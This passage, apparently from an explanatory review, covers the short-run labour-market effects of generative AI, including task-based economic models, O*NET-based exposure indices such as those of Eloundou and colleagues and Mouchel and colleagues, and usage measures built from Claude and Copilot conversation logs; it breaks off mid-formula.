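# Short-run effects of generative AI on work: exposure, productivity, earnings and employment

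## Jobs as bundles of tasks, and how economists look for an effect

Generative AI refers to AI systems, mainly large language models, that produce text, code or images on request. A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to continue or answer what a user types. Researchers had worked with such programs for some years, but they reached ordinary workplaces only after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, in November 2022. The short-run effects of generative AI on work are the changes it has caused since then in how quickly people work, what they earn and how many have jobs.

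Use at work spread fast. Gallup polling reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) shows that the share of employed US adults who used AI in their work rose from 21% in mid-2023 to 50% in February 2026. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, ask only about generative AI and find somewhat lower shares, 33% in the third quarter of 2024 and 45% in the second quarter of 2026. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on the same survey, shows 40.5% for August 2026, so the rise has not been perfectly steady.

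### The task view of work

Economists who study a new technology mostly ask which tasks it can do, rather than whether it can do a whole job. They treat an occupation as a task bundle, the set of tasks its workers carry out. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) developed an early and influential version of this approach to explain why industries and firms that adopted computers also employed more graduates. Their paper, *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, sorts tasks by whether a programmer could write down the rules. A machine can complete a routine task by following explicit instructions, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. People do nonroutine tasks without being able to state how, as when they drive through city traffic or read the handwriting on a personal cheque. Computers replace labour in routine tasks and make nonroutine labour more valuable. For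 example, a lawyer does better research with a comprehensive bibliographic search.

Autor and colleagues wrote this down as a production function:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−b) × L_N^b

Here Q is output, L_R and L_N are routine and nonroutine labour, C is computer capital and b is a number between 0 and 1. Computer capital is added to routine labour, so computers replace routine workers one for one when they are cheap enough. The bracket multiplies nonroutine labour, so every extra computer raises how much a nonroutine worker adds to output. US data for 1960 to 1998 fitted the model reasonably well, with labour moving out of routine tasks fastest in the industries that computerised fastest.

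In 2003, Autor and colleagues observed that very few computer systems solved novel problems or formed persuasive arguments. Language models learn from examples and don't need a programmer to spell out the rules, so they can do some of the nonroutine office work that computers had previously only helped people do. The framework still applies, but economists have had to reclassify the tasks.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish several ways in which technology changes the demand for labour. The displacement effect lowers demand because technology takes over tasks that workers used to do. The productivity effect raises it because output becomes cheaper, so customers buy more and employers need more people for the remaining tasks. The reinstatement effect raises it by creating new tasks in which people have the advantage. These effects need not balance. Acemoglu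 and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Reinstatement is probably the hardest effect to see early on, because studies of AI and labour demand naturally work with the occupations that exist today, as Brookings, a Washington research institution, notes in a review of the evidence.

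### Ten workers who become 20% more productive

Suppose ten workers each make 100 units a day, and a new tool raises this to 120. The old output of 1,000 units now needs only 8.3 workers. Whether the firm shrinks to that size depends on how many more units customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

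Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, sets out how output per worker affects employment. Employment is the quantity sold divided by output per worker. If competition lowers the price in proportion to the labour cost per unit, and the wage doesn't change, a 1% rise in output per worker changes employment by (ε − 1)%, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. For a 20% rise, with a constant elasticity, a firm that started with 10 workers needs 10 × 1.2^(ε−1). The price falls by a sixth in every row below.

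| Elasticity of demand | Units sold per day | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 1,095 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 10.0 |
| 1.5 | 1,315 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 1,440 | 12.0 |

The same tool can therefore eliminate one or two jobs or create two. But the table slightly overstates employment because it treats wages as the firm's only cost. If wages are half the cost of a unit, the price falls by only a twelfth. Even with an elasticity of 2, the firm then sells 1,190 units and needs 9.9 workers. If the firm faces little competition and keeps its old price, it sells no more than before and needs 8.3 workers, whatever the elasticity.

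Elasticities also change over time. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more workers. By the later twentieth century most people had all the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts did little to raise sales. Employment of production workers in broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though Bessen attributes some of that loss to trade. His model covers only jobs in the affected industry, and people who leave it may find work in another.

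Nobody knows the relevant elasticities for most of the work that generative AI affects, which helps explain why economists who agree about productivity disagree about jobs. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, the economist Bharat Chandar reports that all 16 forecasters on a *Wall Street Journal* panel, himself included, expected AI to raise productivity. Five expected a net loss of jobs, eight no change and two net growth.

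The example also assumes that the tool raises each worker's whole output by 20%, whereas real tools speed up some tasks and leave others alone. If the tasks in a job are independent of one another, the overall gain is a weighted average of the gains on each task. Often they are not independent. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, describes a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply together, so one task done badly spoils the product. In a job of four tasks, a worker who spends two hours on each at a quality of 1 produces an output of 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. A machine then takes over one task at a quality of 0.8, which is worse than the worker's. The worker spreads the eight hours over the other three tasks, and if quality rises in proportion to time, output becomes 0.8 × 1.33³, or about 1.9. The near-doubling depends on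 that proportionality, which is a generous assumption, but the calculation illustrates how automating part of a job can make the person who does the rest more valuable.

A worker whose job has a single core task has no other core task to shift to. Imas's example is the long-haul truck driver, whose job could disappear once a machine drives reliably. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up substantially at equal quality. It is not a forecast of job loss, because two occupations with the same exposure can have opposite outcomes.

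### O*NET, the list of tasks

Researchers need a list of tasks before they can count the exposed ones, and most US research uses O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with full data. Release 31.0 contains 18,838 task statements and ratings of how important, relevant and frequent the tasks are.

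Researchers work from lists of tasks like the one for customer service representatives on the public site O*NET OnLine. It has 13 tasks for an occupation that employed 2.8 million Americans in 2024. The representatives give customers information by telephone or in person, keep records of complaints, work out charges, review insurance policies to see whether they cover a loss, refer unresolved grievances to other departments, and try to sell additional services. A language model can clearly help with the records, but it is less obvious how it would help with taking a deposit in person. Researchers make such judgements for every task on the list and combine them into an exposure score. The beta score, for instance, is based on whether a language model could halve the time a task takes.

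O*NET's limits affect every such tally. Its task ratings cover frequency and importance but not time spent, so half of an occupation's tasks may not take up half of the working day. Some entries are also more current than others, since the latest release updated only 208 occupations.

### Telling an effect of AI from everything else

Autor and colleagues described the ideal experiment for their own question as a comparison of two identical economies, closed to trade, with a dramatic fall in the price of computing in only one of them. Nobody can run that experiment, so economists use smaller comparisons. An invented insurance company with 200 complaint handlers can illustrate how these work.

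In a randomised trial, the company picks 100 of 200 handlers at random to get an AI assistant. After a month, those with the assistant resolve an average of 11.5 complaints a day, and the others 10. Because chance decided who got the tool, keen or skilled handlers are about equally common in both groups, so the difference of 1.5 is a fair estimate of the assistant's effect. If handlers had chosen for themselves, the comparison would have mixed the tool's effect with any differences between those who volunteered and those who didn't.

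The figure of 1.5 is uncertain because another random assignment would have put different people in each group. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, usually a 95% interval, which is calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of many repetitions of the experiment. If the handlers' daily averages have a standard deviation of three complaints, the interval here runs from about 0.7 to 2.3. With only ten handlers in each group, it would run from about −1 to 4, which is compatible with a harmful tool and also with one that raises output by 40%. A reader therefore learns very little from "no significant effect" in a trial that small, whereas a narrow interval around zero rules out large effects.

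Most employers do not choose at random which workers get an AI assistant. Suppose a company gives one to everyone in its Leeds office and nobody in Cardiff. Over the next quarter, Leeds goes from 10 complaints a day per handler to 12, and Cardiff goes from 9 to 10, perhaps because complaints were simpler that season. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in Cardiff from the change in Leeds, which gives an estimated effect of one complaint a day. This estimate is right only if Leeds would have changed by the same amount as Cardiff without the assistant. No one can observe that, but a researcher can check whether the two offices moved together beforehand. If Leeds had risen from 9 to 10 in the quarter before the assistant arrived, while Cardiff stayed at 9, the gap was already widening by one complaint a quarter. Economists call this a pre-trend, and if it had continued, it would have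 produced the whole estimated effect without the assistant.

Autor and colleagues' finding passed this check, since the shift away from routine tasks was small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before computers spread. The evidence on generative AI is less clear. Brookings cites work by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job postings fell more in AI-exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Exposed occupations may also differ from others in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic, or in how easily the work can be done from home, and either difference could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

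Even a clean comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations measures a relative effect. Suppose the two groups start with the same number of jobs. The exposed occupations lose 3% of theirs, and some of the people who leave find work in the unexposed occupations, where employment rises by 1%. Difference-in-differences gives a fall of 4%, but total employment has fallen by only 1%. A trial inside one insurer can measure how fast claims handlers work, but not whether the company will later sell more policies or hire fewer people.

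### From "AI could do it" to "pay or employment changed"

Anyone who attributes a change in pay or employment to workers' use of AI is claiming that AI could do a task, that people use it for that task, that they then work faster, that output rises, and that pay or employment changes as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them can be true while the next is false. The O*NET task of notifying customers of the result of a claim investigation is an example.

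A language model could draft the letter in well under half the usual time, but nobody uses one because the insurer's lawyers will not let claim files leave its own systems. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) similarly find that clerical and administrative occupations in their national survey tend to have high predicted exposure relative to actual use, and suggest that privacy and compliance barriers may be part of the reason.

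Suppose the lawyers drop their objection. Handlers now use the model for every letter, but a wrong sentence about coverage could be expensive, so they check each draft against the policy. The checking takes as long as the writing used to, so the handlers are no faster even though they all use AI.

With practice the checking gets quicker, and each handler saves half an hour a day. Output may still not rise, because the investigators finish the same number of claims, there are no more letters to send, and the half hour goes into longer phone calls or a less hurried afternoon. Small savings are easy to lose, and the savings that workers report are still small. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of employed US adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week in the second quarter of 2026, and that it assisted 6.3% of all work hours and saved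 2.2% of them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) also found small savings. Among those who had used AI at work that week, a quarter said they saved less than an hour, and 31% said one to two hours.

Finally, suppose the investigators speed up as well, and the department closes 20% more claims with the same staff. Management reviews the pay grades only once a year, so the pass-through, the part of the gain that reaches the worker's pay, is zero for now. Headcount also stays the same, because the company uses the extra capacity to clear a backlog. Once the backlog is gone, the arithmetic of the ten workers applies, and the outcome depends on whether cheaper claims handling brings in more customers.

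Employment can also change even if the earlier claims are false. An employer who expects AI to write the letters next year may stop replacing the handlers who leave this year. Another may have hired too many people after the pandemic and find it more comfortable to blame AI for the cuts. Because of this incentive, Brookings is wary of research based on companies' own statements.

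## Exposure: which tasks a language model could speed up

Economists first measured whether AI could do a task, because this requires no data on what workers have done with the technology. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) produced the measure that most later work uses. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Daniel Rock, worked at the University of Pennsylvania. They call a task exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, could at least halve the time a worker needs for it without making the result worse. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that are exposed, with some tasks counted only in part.

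A task can be rated as exposed even if nobody uses AI for it, as with the insurer's claim letters, because raters judge a written description of the task rather than what workers do. Measures of observed exposure include only tasks for which logs record people using AI.

Exposure also differs from automation. A worker who needs 30 minutes for a report instead of an hour still writes the report. Eloundou and colleagues chose not to separate uses that help a worker from uses that replace one, but they did have GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, rate how completely a language model could take over each task. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) notes that these automation ratings have a correlation of about 0.94 with the main exposure score. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores move together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.) The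 exposure score is therefore unlikely to distinguish jobs where AI helps workers from jobs where it replaces them. Whether faster work reduces employment depends on demand, as the example of the ten workers showed.

### The rubric and its raters

The rater imagines a worker of average expertise who has a laptop, the usual software and the most powerful OpenAI model. Under the 2023 rubric that model handles only text, takes in at most 2,000 words of context, and has no facts from the past year unless the worker supplies them. The rater then puts each task in one of four classes:

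- E0, no exposure: the model cannot halve the time at equal quality. Tasks that need a lot of human contact, such as demonstrations in person, also belong here.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone, through an interface like ChatGPT, can halve the time. Typical cases are writing, translating, coding and summarising a document of medium length.
- E2, exposure through software: the model alone may not be enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would halve the time, for example by searching a company's own records.
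- E3, exposure through images: the time falls substantially once the worker also has a system that can read and create images. Eloundou and colleagues merge this class with E2 in all their results.

Equal quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice, or would not care, that a model had helped. The paper acknowledges that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It was set high because that was easy for raters to apply and because real savings were expected to fall short of the estimates. A task does not count as exposed if AI cuts the time it takes by 40%, while a 50% cut counts as much as a 95% cut.

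The rubric includes example labels, some of them surprising. Cleaning and repairing equipment after an inspection is E0 because most of the work is manual. Applying theoretical expertise to invent new computing technology is E1, on the ground that a model can learn the theory in training. An allergist's prescribing is E2, although the explanation cites the need for a doctor's judgement and mentions no missing software. Negotiating a contract is also E2, with the comment that many people would have to accept new tools first. E2 therefore includes several kinds of doubtful cases, which matters a great deal for the totals.

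People and GPT-4 both applied the rubric. GPT-4 labelled all 19,265 occupation-task pairs in the O\*NET release of the time, using a prompt tuned to match a sample of human labels. The human raters mostly labelled O\*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which many occupations share, and the researchers then used these labels to label the tasks. The researchers labelled activities that clearly needed physical work, and contractors who had reviewed earlier OpenAI models labelled most of the rest. The contractors mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to. For instance, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a counter and an online merchant who emails confirmations.

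People and GPT-4 agreed fairly well on whether a language model could ever help much with a task, but poorly on whether it could do so without further software. They gave the same answer for 82.1% of tasks on whether a task belonged in any exposed class, against roughly 50% by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. They also gave the same answer for 80.8% of tasks on whether a task was directly exposed (E1), but each put only about 15% of tasks in E1, so they would have agreed on about three-quarters by chance. The published figures imply that GPT-4 chose E1 for only about a third of the tasks that people had placed there, and the correlation was 0.22. The two sets of scores are much closer for whole occupations, because errors on single tasks partly cancel in an average.

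### One occupation under three totals

Eloundou and colleagues compute three totals from the labels. The totals differ only in the weight they give to E2 and E3. Alpha counts only direct exposure. Beta, which most researchers use, gives half weight to tasks that need extra software or images, to allow for the investment they require. Zeta gives them full weight. The example below is an invented job, a museum events coordinator, with labels that follow the 2023 rubric.

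| Task | Class | Alpha (direct only) | Beta (half credit) | Zeta (full credit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the text of the events brochure | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Translate the brochure into Spanish | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer booking queries from the box-office records | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Report ticket sales from the museum's database | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Match suppliers' invoices to contracts in the finance system | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
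| Edit photographs for posters | E3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Set out chairs and display boards | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greet speakers and visitors | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check that fire exits are clear | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lead guided tours | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score (average of the ten) | | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If δ is the credit given to a software-dependent task, the coordinator's score is 0.2 + 0.4δ. With the same job and the same technology, a researcher who counts workers in jobs that are "more than half exposed" will include the coordinator only if δ is above 0.75.

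A job's exposure score also depends on how its tasks are weighted. In some of their results, Eloundou and colleagues count tasks that O\*NET marks as core twice as heavily as supplemental ones. If the coordinator's four physical tasks are core and the other six are supplemental, beta falls from 0.4 to 0.29 and zeta from 0.6 to 0.43. The paper's overall results changed little under different weights, but ignoring task importance gave some occupations odd scores, such as a fairly high one for barbers.

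Very different jobs can also have the same beta score. A job with ten E2 tasks scores 0.5, and so does a job with five E1 tasks and five E0 tasks. A worker in the first job would have to wait for somebody to build the software, while a worker in the second could use a chatbot to halve the time on half the tasks straight away.

### Headline figures and what each one counts

The best-known results of the 2023 version are that about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. Both figures use beta, so a job like the museum coordinator's can have six of its ten tasks exposed and still fall outside the 19%.

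The 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, in the journal *Science*, estimates that language models with simple interfaces could affect over half the tasks in roughly 1.8% of jobs, rising to just over 46% once current and likely future software is included. The 1.8% counts only direct exposure, and the 46% gives full credit to tasks that need extra software. The 19% from the 2023 version was a middle point in such a range, so comparing it with the 46% does not show that exposure more than doubled in a year. In the 2023 version's human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed without extra software, and up to 49% with it.

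Exposure also rises with pay and education in these ratings, the reverse of the pattern people had come to expect from automation. None of the workers in jobs that need the least preparation had a beta above 0.5, compared with 34.5% of those in jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree. By the human ratings, survey researchers, writers and interpreters had the highest beta scores, all above 0.8. Thirty-four occupations had no exposed tasks, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics.

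### Earlier indices

Several research teams had scored occupations for exposure to AI before language models were in wide use, and Steele and Cruz compare their methods. Michael Webb (2020) extracted verb-object pairs from the titles of AI patents, looked for similar pairs in O\*NET task descriptions, and scored each occupation by how much of its work the patents covered. Inventors are more likely to patent hardware than a new use of a chatbot, so his index gives more weight to physical devices.

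Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2021) started from ten AI applications, such as translation and image recognition. They asked 2,000 people on a crowdwork site whether each application could be used for each of 52 human abilities listed in O\*NET, then scored occupations by how much they rely on those abilities. Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock (2018) had crowdworkers rate work activities against 23 criteria for "suitability for machine learning", including whether a computer can read the inputs and how much harm a mistake would do. Their occupational scores all lie between 2.83 and 3.91 on a 1-to-5 scale, so they differ little between jobs. An older and much-quoted index by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne (2017) instead gives the probability that a machine could take over a whole job.

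Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with these indices by regressing the scores on all of them together, along with measures of routine work. The older measures explained between 60% and 71% of the variation. Suitability for machine learning had a clear positive association with the new scores, Webb's AI index had a weaker one, and Frey and Osborne's had a negative one. An earlier version of the Felten index had almost no association once the other measures were included, though on its own it could still rank jobs in a similar order.

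Steele and Cruz find that the exposure indices published since 2020 all associate higher exposure with higher salaries and more complex work, though they differ a good deal on particular occupations. This agreement modestly supports ranking better-paid, more complex work as more exposed, because the indices draw on sources as different as patents, crowdworkers and GPT-4. It does not support any particular level of exposure, since the indices do not share a unit.

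### How one weight decides who is exposed

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) is the most thorough test of these choices so far. The study used seven openly available AI models from six developers to label each of the 18,796 occupation-task pairs in a recent O\*NET release. The classes are still E0 to E3, but the imagined tool is now a 2026 agent, a chatbot that can plan several steps ahead, browse the web and work in email, spreadsheets and documents using the worker's login.

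Each model labelled the tasks twice. In one run it saw only the task and the occupation. In the other it also received up to five passages from recent news and research, and six O\*NET facts about the workplace, such as how often the job requires face-to-face discussion. Mouchel and colleagues also told it in this run to split the task into steps and label it by the step that takes the most time. They then combined the seven labels in two ways. The uncalibrated index is a plain average. For the calibrated index, they weighted the models to fit records of which tasks people do with Anthropic's Claude.

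The new labels differ from the 2023 ones mainly in the share of tasks in the software- and image-dependent classes. GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks there, while the seven models, when given the extra material, put only 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven labeled more tasks as directly exposed (E1) than GPT-4, which put 13.5% in that class. Which index shows higher exposure therefore depends on how much credit software-dependent tasks get. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5. Both new indices in it use the extra material.

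| Credit for software-dependent tasks (δ) | 2023 GPT-4 labels | New index, uncalibrated | New index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the old labels, the share of workers counted as exposed ranges from about 4% to about 57%, depending on the credit δ. At half credit it is 27.7%, well above the original 19%, probably in part because GPT-4 gave higher scores than people did. The calibrated index counts fewer exposed workers than the old labels at half credit but more at quarter credit. Whether AI exposure looks higher or lower than economists thought in 2023 therefore depends partly on the choice of δ.

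Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the choice of δ, because it is a judgement about how much unrealised potential should count today. This is right if the index is meant to describe potential. It is less convincing if the index is meant to predict something, because one can then test which δ predicts best, as their own results partly do. Across occupations, the 2023 labels match observed Claude use best at half credit, with a correlation of 0.64. The new uncalibrated labels do best with no credit, at 0.675, though they are nearly as good at a quarter. This suggests that the half credit in beta was making up for an E1 class that was too narrow. The comparison favours the 2023 labels, however, because Anthropic's usage measure automatically gives zero to every task they put in E0.

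Calibration also needs care. Only 7.6% of the matched tasks had recorded Claude use above Anthropic's cut-off, so the fit favoured whichever model gave the lowest scores. Alibaba's Qwen3 got half the weight, and two of the seven models got none. People who use Claude at work are also disproportionately in well-paid office jobs. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the share in occupations scoring above 0.5 falls from 4.7% under the 2023 labels to 0.5% under the calibrated index. Among the highest-paid fifth, it rises from 34.2% to 38.4%. A retraining programme that used the calibrated index would direct more of its money to the better paid, so Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated version for describing what AI can do.

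### Hard cases

General paediatricians score 0.48 under the 2023 labels, probably more because the E2 class is broad than because a language model could speed up much of their work. An occupation can score 0.48 if nearly all its tasks are E2, and the rubric's own example puts an allergist's prescribing in that class. It is hard to believe that a language model could halve the time on about half of a job that consists largely of examining children and talking to their parents.

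Paediatricians' score falls to 0.05 in the calibrated index. This fits the halving test much better for hands-on work, because a language model can do little to shorten a visit, but it may be too low for paperwork. Critical care nurses document patients' histories, and people use Claude for that task, yet its calibrated score is only 0.20. Of the 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use, 304 are unexposed in the calibrated index and 159 in the uncalibrated one. Some of these scores are consistent with the recorded use, because a tool can be worth using without halving the time. A score near zero therefore means that a language model has no way to halve the time a task takes, though it may still be useful.

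Other old labels were wrong. GPT-4 had assigned E1 to the tasks of flight attendants announcing delays, firefighters reporting conditions to their superiors by two-way radio, and phlebotomists explaining to patients how they will take blood. A chatbot could draft the words in seconds, but the time goes into saying them. The instruction to label a task by its slowest step is meant to prevent such errors, but Mouchel and colleagues tested it only together with the rest of the extra material, so its separate effect is unknown.

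Court reporters are harder to judge. They drop from 0.96 to 0.21, and Mouchel and colleagues list them with jobs built around physical presence or live interaction. But court reporters produce written transcripts, and speech-to-text software existed before ChatGPT. If that software can already do much of the work, it is unclear how much of the time saved to attribute to a language model. Eloundou and colleagues also list tasks that existing technology can already automate among those that people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating.

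Some scores rose, including those of market research analysts (from 0.50 to 0.89) and paralegals (from 0.53 to 0.86), because much of their work consists of finding, reading and summarising documents. An agent with a browser can collect competitors' prices by itself, whereas the chatbot of 2023 needed someone to build a tool for it.

No one has checked the new labels against the judgement of people who do these jobs. The best outside test uses a separate classification of tasks as physical or not. Given a physical and a non-physical task, the uncalibrated index ranks the non-physical one as more exposed 89% of the time, against 82% for the 2023 labels. Part of that gain comes from averaging seven models, which gives finer scores than a single label with three possible values. After rounding to the same three values, the figure is 83%, and the calibrated index does worse than the old labels.

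### Can labels from 2023 describe the agents of 2026?

Read literally, the 2023 rubric is out of date. Its examples of software still to be built include tools that summarise documents longer than 2,000 words and tools that fetch current facts from the internet, and ordinary chatbots now do both. For the museum coordinator, an agent that can log in to the box-office system could probably halve the time spent on booking queries and sales reports, which would move both tasks from E2 to E1. Alpha would then rise from 0.2 to 0.4 and beta from 0.4 to 0.5, but zeta would stay at 0.6 because both tasks already counted in full towards it.

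Mouchel and colleagues' comparison shows that E2 had a mixed record as a forecast. Of the 7,641 pairs that GPT-4 placed in the software- or image-dependent classes, the calibrated index moves 18% up to direct exposure, leaves 41% where they were, and moves 41% down to no exposure. The downward moves reflect stricter judgement about site inspections, live negotiations and presentations to a jury, for which the 2023 raters had imagined a tool. The old labels therefore understate what agents can do with documents and overstate what software can do for work in person, and these errors partly cancel in an average.

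The labels were also unstable. In an earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), the same MIT team asked a model to label tasks without any evidence, then changed only its temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. More than 20% of the labels changed, compared with fewer than 1.6% when the prompt included retrieved evidence and workplace facts. Stable labels can still be wrong, but researchers can't rely much on labels that vary at random.

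Changing the model used as the rater has a similar effect. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) compares three AI raters and finds that the level of exposure depends on the rater, but the broad relationship with other exposure indices does not. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), raters give each British work task a probability of belonging to each exposure class, and the spread between raters carries through into the labour market estimates. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) replaces the rubric with simulations. The two methods agree closely about which skills go with at least moderate exposure, with writing and reading comprehension near the top, but the simulations spread high exposure more evenly across kinds of work.

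One remedy for ageing labels is to score each task at several stages of AI capability. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) does this for four successive stages, splitting each task into three to six subtasks with fixed shares of the time and using three AI raters. Each occupation then has four scores, and the differences between them show where a more capable system would matter. The scores for later stages still rest on speculation, as E2 did.

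The age of the labels matters more for some uses than for others. The old beta scores still work well for sorting occupations into more and less exposed groups, as most employment studies do. Their rank correlation with the calibrated index is 0.92, though it drops to 0.54 if only direct exposure counts. The old labels are poor for single tasks. Among tasks that GPT-4 had placed in any exposed class, its score identifies the ones people do with Claude barely better than chance, at 54%, compared with 64% for the new indices. Neither set of labels gives a single count of exposed workers, as the table above shows.

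Old exposure labels have an advantage in studies of what has happened since 2022, because a score fixed in 2023 cannot reflect later changes in who adopted AI, whereas a score built on usage logs can. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) changed only the platform data behind the exposure score in an employment regression, and the estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9. Old labels are a disadvantage when economists use exposure shares to estimate the effect on total output, as Acemoglu has done, because these estimates need the right level of exposure for today's systems, and a good ranking is not enough.

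The 2026 labels will also become outdated, and may already understate exposure. The seven raters are fairly small models judging what larger, more capable systems can do, which may make them conservative, as Mouchel and colleagues point out. The news articles used as evidence end in June 2026 and come mostly from business and technology outlets, so there is little evidence on physical and in-person work. The team designed the index to be re-run as new evidence arrives, and keeps each dated version for comparison.

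## Use: which tasks are in fact done with AI

Exposure scores are based on judgements about written task descriptions. Since 2025, AI companies have also published measures based on records of what people ask their chatbots to do, and economists have surveyed workers and firms directly. These sources all show that people use AI mostly for work with documents, data and code, but their results for particular jobs differ a good deal.

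### How a conversation becomes an O\*NET task

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes the best-known measure of this kind, the Anthropic Economic Index. Its researchers have Claude answer fixed questions about anonymised transcripts, including how complex the task was, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, education or personal (Anthropic, January 2026). Claude also matches each conversation to an O\*NET task. It will probably match a request for a letter rejecting an insurance claim to a claims handler's task, whatever the user's job.

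Anthropic (2026) also labels each conversation by how the person worked with Claude. In its June edition, a conversation counts as automating use if the person hands over the task with little or no further input. The person may give a single instruction, such as to translate a document, or go back and forth with Claude, for example by asking for a more casual version of an email it has edited. Conversations in which the person and Claude work on the task together count as complementary use.

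Use is labelled "automating" based only on the conversation. A worker who has Claude translate a leaflet and then corrects it in a word processor is counted under automating use, because the log doesn't record the corrections. The choice of product also matters. The median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that does so in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and other long tasks, has a single human prompt.

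The logs do not show users' occupations, so if a manager has Claude write a script, the index attributes that use to programmers. A survey that Anthropic linked to usage data suggests that such mismatches are common. Managers made up 23% of the roughly 9,700 respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions.

### Copilot conversations and the applicability score

In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, all at Microsoft, studied a random sample of about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. They matched the conversations to O\*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", and could match a conversation to several. Many occupations share these activities, so the team did not have to guess an occupation for each conversation. To check success, they used a second sample of 100,000 conversations in which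 users had clicked a thumbs up or down.

Tomlinson and colleagues matched every conversation to work activities twice, once for what the user wanted to achieve and once for what the AI did. If someone asks how to stop a dishwasher leaking, the user's goal is to repair equipment and the AI's action is to explain a repair. In 40% of conversations, the two lists had no activity in common. The researchers interpret a match on the user's side as a sign that AI can assist an occupation, and a match on the AI's side as a sign that it can do some of the occupation's work itself. Under this interpretation, the dishwasher conversation suggests that AI can help repairers and might compete with people who give technical advice.

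OpenAI's GPT-4o did the matching. It first summarised the goal and the action in O\*NET's style, and the researchers ranked all 332 activities by their similarity to the summaries. GPT-4o then judged whether each activity matched, in batches of 20. On a test set of conversations, its agreement with human labellers was 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two humans was only 0.51, because the boundaries between activities are vague.

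An occupation's applicability score adds up, over its activities:

[share of use ≥ 0.05%] × completion rate × scope × weight

The bracket is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use and 0 otherwise. The completion rate is the fraction of conversations in which Copilot finished the task, as classified by a model. Scope is the fraction of conversations in which Copilot showed it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight reflects how important the activity is to the occupation. An activity that meets the 0.05% threshold and has a weight of 0.2, a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope of 0.5 adds 0.08 to the score. The researchers calculate one score from users' goals and another from the AI's actions, then average them.

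The scores are useful mainly for comparing occupations. Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 0.05% cut-off so that as few occupations as possible would have all or none of their activities above it, and a different cut-off would change every score. The ranking of occupations is more robust, and the scores have a correlation of 0.73 with those of Eloundou and colleagues. The correlation between Tomlinson and colleagues' scores and wages is only 0.13, much weaker than the exposure indices would suggest.

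### Observed exposure as a formula

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combine usage logs with the beta score. They use Claude data from August and November 2025, including traffic from companies that build Claude into their own software through its programming interface, the API. The score for a task is

r = U × F × α

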